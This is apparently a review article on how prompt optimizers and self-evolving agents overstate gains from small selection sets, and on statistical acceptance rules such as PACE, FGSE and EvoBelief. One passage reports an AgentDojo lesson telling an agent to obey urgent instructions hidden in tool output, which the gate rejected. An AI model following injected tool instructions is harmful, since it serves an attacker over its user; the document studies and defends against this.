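Across the four settings, loops with 16 items kept 69 changes, and 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. Six of the 19 losses were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of a comparison on 600 items, so some of those six changes may have been harmless.

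### A lucky incumbent is hard to replace

When a loop reuses its selection set, the current instruction's score still includes the luck that helped it win. Suppose the current instruction got 12 of 16 items right (75%), although its true accuracy is 60%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% has to get at least 13 right to replace it. If the two instructions' results are independent, that will happen about 25% of the time. If both were tested on 16 new items, the rewrite would win about two times in three.

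Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It can block real improvements, but it also blocks harmful rewrites, which are more common after the first round.

The incumbent's luck accumulates in their data. With 16 items, and after subtracting the starting instruction's inflation, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, the inflation rose from zero to 1.7 points. When a change replaced an already selected incumbent, its gain was also overstated by less than the formula predicts for fresh items (5.2 points instead of 9.7 on the 16-item sets). Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a rewrite has to overcome the incumbent's luck before it shows any gain.

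It is less clear that lock-in does any harm. In a group of runs with 256 items, 16% of the rewrites in the last ten rounds had a positive held-out effect, but only 1.7% scored higher than the incumbent on the selection set. Most of those positive effects were below 1.8 points and could have been zero, so they may not be missed improvements. Only 2.3% of the late rewrites were better by more than 1.8 points.

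Drawing new selection items each round prevents the current instruction from keeping a lucky score. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. Over three runs, the loops with new items kept 33 changes, compared with 16 when items were reused, but their average held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. They also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from, so the difference may not be due to the new items alone. The results don't support the idea that removing lock-in would improve the final instruction, and reusing the items may even have protected the loops that did so from bad rewrites.

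### Better starting points and two prompt optimizers

Few developers start from a one-sentence prompt, so Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs and let it continue from there. They also tested two widely available prompt optimizers.

GEPA proposes new prompts based on what went wrong on small batches of training tasks. *GEPA* (2025) describes batches of three tasks and a separate validation set for comparing candidates. That validation set is a selection set in the sense used here, because GEPA uses its scores to choose which prompt to return. MIPROv2 first generates a pool of candidate instructions, then searches among them using validation scores.

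The table gives the average gain over the starting prompt, in points:

| Method and task | Measured gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
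| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from its own best prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from its own best prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When the starting point was already competent, nearly all of the gain measured on 16 items was false. Hu and Tang added four of the eight greedy-loop runs after seeing the first four, so the results for that loop need some caution. The first four runs alone showed the same pattern, with measured gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points and held-out changes of −2.2 and zero.

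A larger selection set was worth the extra evaluation for MIPROv2, whose held-out gain on TREC doubled when it used 256 items instead of 16. It compared almost the same candidates in both conditions, so the larger set helped by improving its choice among them. With 16 items, several candidates often tied for first place. MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which in three of the ten runs was the starting prompt.

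GEPA's held-out gain was about the same with the 16-item set as with the 256-item set. GEPA was limited to 1,000 scored answers, and each full check of a new candidate on the 256-item set used about a quarter of them. With 16 items, GEPA could make about ten times as many attempts at a better prompt, which seems to have made up for choosing less accurately among them. A developer with a fixed number of scored answers may therefore do as well with a small selection set, as long as nobody treats the score on that set as a measure of progress.

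These results apply to the validation scores that a user sees during a run. The gains in the original GEPA paper come from separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them.

### The same error with agents

Hu and Tang didn't test agents, whose tasks take longer and whose grades are often less reliable. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that searches a document collection and writes a cited report. On 24 validation tasks, the agent's average score rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, it rose by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781.

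The measured gain was 12.3 points too high, and luck in both prompts' scores contributed. The starting prompt scored 3.0 points lower on the 24 tasks than on the held-out tasks, and the chosen prompt scored 9.3 points higher.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set with a noisy judge, and its size roughly fits that explanation. The held-out results imply a standard error of about 6.5 points for a comparison on 24 tasks. GEPA produced six new candidates, and the best of six equally good ones would look about 8 points better by chance if their errors were independent. The remaining difference could easily be luck in a single run. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, even though nearly half of the chosen prompt was a list of answers to training questions. The validation tasks covered different topics, and the list didn't raise the agent's score even on the questions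 it answered.

The number of attempts matters as much as the size of the gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that two optimizers each raised the same model's score on maths problems by 6.0 points. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice, made 20 comparisons on 50 problems. In a simulation, the best of 20 useless edits typically seemed 6.2 points better, and SkillOpt's gain shrank to 0.4 points on the test problems. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 problems. Useless candidates would have reached a gain of 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and GEPA's gain on the test problems was 4.4 points.

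Chance doesn't explain every failure to generalise. With a second model, SkillOpt raised the selection score on questions about Wikipedia articles from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. The 15.6-point gain is well beyond the gains luck produced in the simulation for the first model. The advice may have fitted something particular to the selection questions.

An agent's score also varies when it repeats exactly the same tasks. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the score on 48 planning tasks had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If a developer keeps the best of K candidates, this source alone adds an average overstatement of at most

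2.3 × √(2 ln K)

For four candidates, that is 3.8 points. Averaging four runs of each candidate would halve it. But repeated runs can't show whether the 48 tasks represent other work, so the study also used 72 held-out tasks.

More candidates can make the choice harder for agents too. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested agents that write advice for themselves while trading in a simulated market. When the number of candidate updates rose from one to four, the best available update improved by 0.496 on the benchmark's scale. But the gap between that update and the one the agent saved widened by 0.163, so agents missed about a third of the possible gain. Performance improved slightly on similar markets and fell when market conditions changed.

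A skill can bring a real improvement even when its measured gain is too high. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), 9 of 11 skills chosen by validation score also raised the test score, by between 0.5 and 37.7 points. But in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), 10 of 36 skills from existing methods made the agent perform worse on test tasks than it did with no skill. The selection score alone isn't enough to distinguish the skills that help from those that hurt.

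### What it costs to measure the real gain

The simplest remedy is to set some items aside and use them to score only the starting and final instructions. Hu and Tang compared this kind of audit with measuring the gain on the loop's own selection set. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias, 16-item loops | Typical error, 16-item loops | Typical error, 256-item loops |
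|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set score | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Selection-set score, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

An audit on 64 held-out items removes the average bias and takes a tenth as many evaluations as a 16-item loop already uses. But a single audit's estimate is still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average true gain of 6.2 points in those runs. With 256 selection items, the selection-set score was closer to the truth than a 64-item audit despite being biased slightly upward, so a small held-out set is most useful when the selection set is also small.

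Shrinking the measured gains requires no extra evaluations. The method estimates how much of the spread among the rewrites is real and reduces each winner's lead accordingly. *SAGE* (2026) applies a similar correction to a claimed cumulative gain of 29.4%. The noise in each comparison was larger than the true spread, so the correction discards more than half of the winner's distance from the average. In Hu and Tang's loops, shrinkage corrected the average across all runs but left biases of up to 8.5 points in individual settings. It also can't detect luck that all the rewrites share from being scored on the same reused items.

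A developer may also want to know how well the whole procedure works, including the choice among candidates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. It takes a shortlist of finished candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items into one part for weighting the candidates and another for measuring them. With the default setting, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. That average may differ from the performance of the one prompt the developer would use.

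The number of held-out jobs needed depends on how often the old and new instructions give different results. Let d be the result with the new instruction minus the result with the old one on the same job, so d is 1, 0 or −1. If d has variance v and the true gain is Δ, a test that detects the gain four times out of five needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / Δ²

With a variance of 0.2 and a gain of 10 points, the test needs 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.01, or 157 jobs. The variance would be 0.2 if the new instruction fixed about 15.5% of jobs and broke 5.5%. Since the agent has to do each job with both instructions, the test takes 314 runs. Testing each instruction on a separate group of jobs would take about 350 jobs per group, or 700 runs in total, to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. Using the same jobs for both instructions therefore takes less than half as many runs, but an agent serving real customers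 often can't do the same job twice.

Smaller gains take many more jobs to detect. A gain of 5 points takes about 630 jobs if the variance is 0.2, or 315 if it is 0.1. With only 30 held-out jobs and a variance of 0.2, the true gain would have to be about 23 points to be detected.

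## A statistical test before each change

Greedy acceptance keeps a change even if the agent gets only one more task right with it, though chance often produces a lead that small. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts, under which a change is kept only if its lead would be unlikely without a real improvement. The rule is meant to prevent false commits, which are changes that a system keeps even though they bring no real improvement.

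### A bet on each task that separates the versions

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) runs the current version and the proposed version on the same tasks. If both succeed or both fail, the test discards the task as a tie. Every other task is a win or a loss for the proposed version. If the proposed version is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss.

The test turns these results into a betting game. It starts with a stake E of 1 and bets a fraction λ of the stake that the new version will win the next separating task. After each result, it updates the stake:

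E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. ZayxShawn bets half the stake, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The system adopts the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. The new version needs ten wins if it loses once and eleven if it loses twice. If the two versions get different results on one task in five, the agent needs about 40 tasks to find eight that differ, and it has to do each task twice.

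The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false commit to 5%. Suppose the new version is no better and wins half of the separating tasks. Each bet then multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. These average to 1, so the expected stake stays at 1 whatever the stopping rule. Let p be the chance that the stake ever reaches 20. If the test stops there, those cases contribute at least 20p to the expected stake, and the other cases can't offset this because the stake is never negative. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality. If the new version is worse, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is lower still.

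An ordinary significance test isn't valid with this kind of early stopping, because its 5% error rate holds only for a single test on a number of results fixed in advance. Someone who repeated an exact one-sided test after every separating task, and stopped at the first significant result, would accept a useless change about 10% of the time within 18 such tasks.

### What 40 tasks can detect

The protection against false commits makes it harder to accept real improvements. The table gives the chance that each rule keeps three invented changes after a test on 40 tasks, the size of the development set in ZayxShawn's experiments:

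| Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Real gain | Greedy acceptance keeps it | PACE keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 10.5% | None | 43% | 0.4% |
| 15.5% | 5.5% | 10 points | 90% | 8% |
| 33% | 3% | 30 points | Nearly 100% | 87% |

PACE almost never keeps the useless change, but it also rejects the ten-point improvement more than nine times out of ten.

More tasks would help the test confirm that improvement, but not every real improvement. When the test bets half the stake each time, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63% of the separating tasks. A change that fixes six tasks for every four it breaks is a real improvement, yet PACE would keep it less than half the time even with unlimited tasks. Betting 20% of the stake would suit that change better, but the test would then need more wins to confirm a large gain.

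### Experiments with no gain and with a large one

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on school maths problems from GSM8K. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt. The acceptance rule used the 40 development tasks, and 120 separate audit tasks measured the effect of each edit that a rule kept. A kept edit counted as a false commit if accuracy on the audit tasks didn't rise.

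In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied at random from one attempt to the next. The averages over three runs were:

| Model | Changes kept by greedy acceptance | Share false | Effect on accuracy | Changes kept by PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | None | 0.0 |

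Many of the false commits were probably harmless. The 3B model made over 13 of them per run without losing accuracy, and the 1.5B model's loss varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. The labels are also uncertain, because 120 tasks are too few to distinguish a small gain from none. The difference in the number of changes is much clearer.

Betting wasn't essential to this result. A paired test on a fixed number of tasks also kept fewer than one change per run, as did a method that limits the rate of false discoveries across rounds. Like PACE, both rules require more than a one-task lead to keep a change.

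In another experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would bring a large, known gain. With the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance and PACE both gained 57 points over five runs. Greedy acceptance kept 3.4 changes per run, 42% of them false, while PACE kept only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy runs varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance.

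PACE lost some of its advantage when the harmful instruction was milder. Removing that instruction added about 18 points. Greedy acceptance achieved the full gain on average, while PACE gained 14 points. Many useful edits to an already good prompt would add much less than 18 points, and PACE would miss more of them.

### A guarantee for one candidate

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. The number may be much lower. The useless change in the 40-task example has only a 0.4% chance of passing, but at least one of 100 such changes would still pass about 30% of the time. ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE offers no guarantee for a whole run.

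One way to get such a guarantee is to divide a single error budget among all the tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a sequential test that gives each new edit a smaller share than the last. Each edit then needs stronger evidence to pass. If 100 edits shared a 5% budget equally, PACE's stake would have to reach 2,000 instead of 20, which takes 19 straight wins. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tried two existing rules that limit the chance of any false commit in a run. Over 30 runs each, one rule accepted no changes and the other accepted three.

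Hu and Tang point out that even PACE's guarantee for a single candidate depends on two conditions that self-improving systems often break. The first is that nobody has chosen the candidate for its score on the test tasks. In their loops, the rule considers only the best of four rewrites. If all four are useless, the chance that at least one would pass can be as high as 20%. A developer can correct for this by raising the required stake to 80, which takes 11 straight wins to reach.

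The second condition is that the tasks are fresh, because reusing tasks can bias the test in either direction. If the model that proposes changes has already seen failures on the test tasks, it can write advice that fits only those tasks. The new version will then win more than half of the separating tasks without being better in general. Lock-in can have the opposite effect and make the test reject a real improvement. The 5% limit doesn't account for either effect.

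### Three stricter rules over whole runs

In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was an exact test of wins against losses at the 5% level. It used all the selection items at once and did not correct for choosing the best of four rewrites.

The second rule, select-then-confirm, chooses the best rewrite on half of the selection items and keeps it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. This removes the bias from choosing among the four rewrites, at least in the first round. But with 16 items, only eight remain for confirmation. If the two versions get different results on one item in five, a useless rewrite will pass about a third of the time, and a rewrite with a real gain of ten points will fail about 40% of the time.

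The third rule, the Bayes gate, combines a rewrite's measured gain with what earlier runs showed about typical rewrites. Suppose their true effects average μ with a standard deviation of s, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of e. The rule that gives the best expected result for one decision is to keep the highest-scoring rewrite if its measured gain is above

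−μ × e² / s²

In the pilot runs of the 7B model on TREC, rewrites after the first round had an average effect of −7.2 points and a spread of 7.2 points. If each item adds a noise variance of 0.1, the threshold is 8.7 points with 16 items and 0.5 points with 256. Hu and Tang's gate also accounted for the error that all four rewrites share.

The upper rows give the average held-out gain in points over eight runs with 16 selection items, and the last two rows count changes across all four settings:

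| Model and task | Greedy | Exact test | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes kept in 32 runs | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| Harmful changes kept | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. The exact test kept no harmful changes, but it kept so few changes that it lost most of the available gain on TREC. On average, select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the Bayes gate 2.1 points below, though both differences could be chance. The Bayes gate did significantly worse only on GSM8K, where its estimate of typical rewrites came from a single pilot run. With 64 items, greedy acceptance again had the highest average gain across the four settings,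 at 9.3 points, compared with 7.7 to 8.6 for the others.

A confirmation test can still catch individual false gains. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that edits itself overnight completed more tasks after one set of edits, though never by more than two standard errors. The improvement didn't hold up on reserved tasks, so the agent withdrew the edits.

### How both findings can hold

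Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on single decisions with fresh items, not over whole runs. It did better than greedy acceptance on small sets. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while PACE raised it by 0.02, mainly by rejecting nearly everything. Always choosing the best option would have raised it by 1.40 points. With 128 items, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 points per decision and PACE gained 0.43.

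Earlier whole runs did use a similar betting test, in which the bet changed as results came in. With 64 items, its average gain on TREC was 16.0 points for the 1.5B model and 5.9 for the 7B model, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 for greedy acceptance. Each average comes from only three runs, so the 1.8-point difference for the 1.5B model means little.

The two studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. ZayxShawn mainly counted false commits, whereas Hu and Tang compared final accuracy. Committing a useless change adds a false commit but doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, so a rule can prevent many false commits without making the agent more accurate.

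The studies also differed in how much improvement was possible. In the experiment with no large gain available, rejecting changes could sacrifice almost nothing under PACE. Where a gain was available, it was usually large enough to detect with 40 tasks. The TREC loops offered large early gains, but 16 items rarely provided enough evidence to pass a strict test. Rejecting a good early rewrite there could do more harm than keeping a few bad ones later.

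Greedy acceptance may also have been less prone to error in Hu and Tang's loops, where it kept about two changes per run, compared with 13 to 21 in ZayxShawn's. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once and stored the result, so if the current instruction had scored well by luck, new candidates still had to beat that score. ZayxShawn's agent gave different answers on different attempts. If the loop reran the current prompt each round, a lucky score would not have carried over, and the next candidate would have had a better chance of winning by luck. Neither study tested this explanation.

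Gao and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. They ran PACE and greedy acceptance with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on HotpotQA, DROP (reading comprehension) and APPS (programming). Each of the six combinations of model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds. On a separate test set, 35% to 65% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept brought no improvement. For PACE, that share was zero in five combinations and 7% in the sixth. But PACE accepted only 4% to 16% of the changes that would have helped, compared with 38% to 60% for greedy acceptance. PACE's final score was higher in two combinations and lower in four, and its average gain was 22.4 points, compared with 23.6 for greedy acceptance.

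Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, had an average gain of 24.8 points and beat greedy acceptance in four of the six combinations. Over a whole run, it limits the expected share of kept changes that do serious harm, which is a looser requirement than preventing every false commit. In these experiments, the limit was 30%, and a change counted as seriously harmful only if it lowered the score by at least ten points. The guarantee assumes that the bias from reusing tasks stays within a maximum, which Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating from data.

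*SAGE* reports a larger advantage for a statistical rule, which beat greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. However, a version without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points. That version compared the old and new agents task by task and penalised edits that broke tasks the agent could already do. The results have no error bars, and the test's guarantee again covers only one comparison at a time.

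The choice of acceptance rule therefore depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. For a weak starting prompt and a small selection set, greedy acceptance with a held-out check at the end is reasonable, because a strict test would reject too many real gains. PACE makes more sense for an agent that already works well and keeps proposing changes, especially if each change needs human review or could disrupt other software.

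## Trying a lesson on new cases before storing it

PACE and the other acceptance rules compare two versions of an agent on a general set of tasks. A lesson about rescheduling meetings might affect only two or three of those tasks, so the overall score would barely move whether the lesson was good or bad. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each lesson on cases chosen for it, a method they call Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). The agent works through each case with the lesson in place, whereas EDV's reviewers only read the evidence behind a lesson.

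### How far a lesson reaches

A lesson's scope is the set of situations in which following it helps. One finished job provides at most one example from that set, and no evidence of where the set ends.

Tang and colleagues first studied unfiltered lessons. After each job, an agent wrote a free-form lesson and added it to its prompt. The researchers compared the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of cases: small variations on the original job, new jobs with the same underlying pattern, jobs that looked similar but called for different behaviour, and jobs the agent had already solved.

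The lessons often helped on new jobs with the same pattern but hurt performance on jobs that only looked similar. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on these lookalikes and on jobs the agent could already do. Errors also built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the original job.

Many of the harmful lessons contained something useful. When Tang and colleagues added a condition to these lessons, the lessons kept much of their benefit and did less harm. But the team tested the rewritten lessons on the same cases that had exposed the failures, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new cases.

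### Four parts and 40 test cases

FGSE requires the model to write each lesson in four parts. In a lesson about booking flights, the precondition is that the customer wants a round trip and has given the origin, the destination and both dates. The change in behaviour is to select "round trip" before searching and fill in both dates. The expected effect is a final booking with valid outbound and return flights, and the check is a program that reads the booking database.

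The system applies the lesson temporarily and gathers three groups of test cases, or probes. For each case x it calculates

Δ(x) = score with the lesson − score without it

| Cases | Number | Statistic | Limit for storing the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs the lesson should help | 8 | G, the average of Δ | At least 3 points |
| Jobs chosen to break the lesson | 16 | P, the share where Δ is negative or the expected effect is missing | At most 5% |
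| Jobs the agent already solves | 16 | D, the average drop, counting gains as zero | At most 1 point |

A lesson has to meet all three limits. If it meets the first but fails another, the system may narrow the precondition once and test again. Otherwise, the system rejects a lesson that fails. For each decision, the agent does 40 cases both with and without the lesson, so a single lesson can take 80 runs. The model may propose three lessons after one job.

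When a job can only pass or fail, one failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failure among the 16 cases chosen to break the lesson, or among the 16 solved jobs, is enough to reject it. The requirement to help is much weaker, because one extra success in eight jobs, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, is enough to meet it. If chance alone changes the result on one job in five, equally often in either direction, a useless lesson would reach the required gain about a third of the time. The other 32 cases therefore have to provide nearly all of the protection against bad lessons.

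One lesson, drawn from a calendar task in AppWorld, was to edit the existing event instead of creating a new one whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores on the target cases by 10.4 points, but it failed 3 of the 16 cases chosen to break it. The agent had also followed it when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a change to a reminder. Scores on solved jobs fell by an average of 2.7 points.

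Before narrowing a lesson, the system looks for a condition that separates the failures from the successes. For the best condition it finds, it adds the share of safe cases excluded to the share of failures still let through. For the calendar lesson, the sum was only 0.07. The narrower lesson applied when exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. Its gain was smaller, at 7.6 points, but it failed none of the 16 cases and the drop on solved jobs was 0.8 points, so the system stored it.

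One lesson from AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, told the agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The lesson helped on several target cases but failed 5 of the 16 cases designed to break it. Its separation score was 0.31, and the system rejected it.

In their mathematical analysis, Tang and colleagues assume that the final test uses cases that played no part in narrowing the lesson. Their algorithm builds new sets of cases for the narrower lesson, but it has no explicit step to exclude old cases.

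### What a clean record can prove

If a lesson fails a proportion p of cases like those in the test, its chance of passing n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
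| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A lesson that passes all 16 of FGSE's cases could still fail on one in six similar cases. A lesson that fails on 10% of similar cases has a 19% chance of passing all 16. The system would need 59 passes without a failure to show that the true failure rate is below the 5% limit.

Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the gate, which compares a confidence bound with each limit. Their bound is more cautious and would require about 160 clean results, even for a single lesson with the whole 5% error allowance assigned to this one measure. In their experiments they used the observed rates instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover the lessons they stored.

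The percentages come from cases chosen to be difficult, so a lesson may fail much less often in ordinary work. But with only about eight cases per lesson, Tang and colleagues caught roughly twice as many bad lessons by choosing cases this way as by choosing them at random.

### Fewer harmful lessons

FGSE's main results cover web browsing, everyday apps, customer service and long conversations. The table compares FGSE with ACE, the running playbook of advice, both using the DeepSeek-V3.1 model. It also includes versions of FGSE with one part changed. A stored lesson counts as harmful if it lowers scores on held-out tasks.

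| Method | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, updated during use | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| FGSE | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| FGSE without cases chosen to break lessons | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| FGSE without solved jobs | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| FGSE with a language model as the check | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |

The results from the changed versions of FGSE support using both kinds of case. But without the cases chosen to break lessons, FGSE stored a larger share of harmful lessons than ACE, even though ACE doesn't test lessons on new cases before storing them. FGSE may propose riskier lessons to begin with, so comparing it with ACE doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

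The rates are also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons, and those 104 had an average falsification failure rate of 1.28%. If each lesson had been tested on a single set of 16 cases, every stored lesson should have had a rate of zero, so this average probably includes repeated runs or extra cases. Across benchmarks, the rate of harmful updates ranged from 1.9% to 13.1%, with a simple average of 7.4%, but these rates may cover a different set of lessons from the 3.6% figure.

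FGSE completed 39.8% of WebArena tasks, compared with 26.4% for ACE, and 78.8% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 68.2%. Its lead was smaller over the strongest competing method on WebArena, which replays past experience and used GPT-4o. With that same model, FGSE completed 39.2% of tasks, compared with 36.7%. Removing the cases chosen to break lessons lowered FGSE's score by 2.4 points on WebArena and 3.0 on AppWorld, which is a better estimate of what those cases contribute than the gaps between methods. These results all come from older models. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini completed a larger share of WebArena tasks without any memory than FGSE did, so a current agent may have less to gain.

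### Rules that an agent can lose again

A lesson can pass every test and become false later, when a website or a tool changes. FGSE monitors stored lessons and stops retrieving those that too often fail to have their expected effect. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this continued testing the centre of its method.

Their agent writes rules about how its surroundings respond, not advice about what to do. Each rule has the form "if condition C holds, action A produces result Y". In ALFWorld, for example, one rule is that a fridge cools an object only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The agent forms rules when a result contradicts its prediction or when it lacks a fact that would change its next step. It can keep several competing rules until later results show which ones hold.

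In most of the experiments, a rule needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects before the agent may act on it. At least one supporting result must be independent of any decision the rule influenced. Successes that come from following the rule don't count as independent support, so a useless rule can't gain credit for jobs that would have succeeded anyway.

The agent can also use some of a job's steps to run an experiment, if the result could change what it does next. Before running it, the agent decides which results would support the rule and which would refute it, and it counts an ambiguous result as neither. After a counterexample, the agent narrows the rule to the cases its remaining evidence supports. It stops using the rule if too little evidence remains, and retires it after repeated counterexamples if no support is left.

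MiniGrid, a small grid world, shows the cycle. The agent has to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, then the green key works instead, and the agent isn't told about the change. In one series, an experiment in episode 5 supported a rule that the blue key opens the door. The rule didn't account for whether the door was already unlocked, and the agent retired it within three decisions. A better rule followed in episode 6 and worked through episode 20, then failed in episodes 21 and 22. By episode 26, the agent had confirmed a new rule for the green key.

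Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.6% of 240 episodes with this method and 1.3% without learned rules, on MiniGrid layouts not used in development. These versions of the game required an unexpected step, such as closing the door before lifting the box. In an easier version, the success rates were 81% with the method and 49% without learned rules.

The more ordinary benchmarks better show the usual gain. In the runs below, every agent could also retrieve records of individual steps from earlier tasks. WorldEvolver, a rival method, also updates its knowledge of the environment during use.

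| Benchmark and model | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.8% | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% |

EvoBelief's lead over the agent with no learned rules was statistically significant in all four rows, but its lead over WorldEvolver was significant only in the first. EvoBelief ran no live experiments on ALFWorld, so its rules there came from the results of its ordinary work.

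Wang and colleagues also tested the method on MiniGrid with parts removed. Without live experiments, success fell from 79.2% to 0.4%. On another set of layouts, success was 68.3% when the agent could act on a rule after its first supporting result and 69.6% when it couldn't. Wang and colleagues report this difference of three episodes out of 240 as a null result.

This result does not prove the value of requiring independent confirmation, the part of the method most relevant to chance patterns. MiniGrid is a poor place to test that requirement because an action in a given state always has the same effect there, so one clear observation is nearly as good as two. In a less predictable setting, two observations may be too few. If a result occurs half the time anyway, a false rule that predicts it will pass its first two tests one time in four. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random environments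 would need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

A single test can be strong evidence if the rule makes a precise prediction. In Reactor Lab, part of a benchmark of simulated scientific discovery, the agent has to find a formula that links a crystal's properties to the frequency that activates a reactor. One agent's formula was 105.00 times the crystal's temperature plus 95.96. For a crystal it hadn't used to fit the formula, this predicted 1,966.05 Hz, and the reactor activated at that setting. The reactor activates only within 2 Hz of the correct frequency, and the frequencies that worked in these tests ranged from about 1,400 to 7,300 Hz, so a random guess in that range would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

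With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal Reactor Lab tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones. The three other methods completed none. Most lessons about office work predict only that a job will succeed. Jobs often succeed without the lessons, so these lessons need far more tests.

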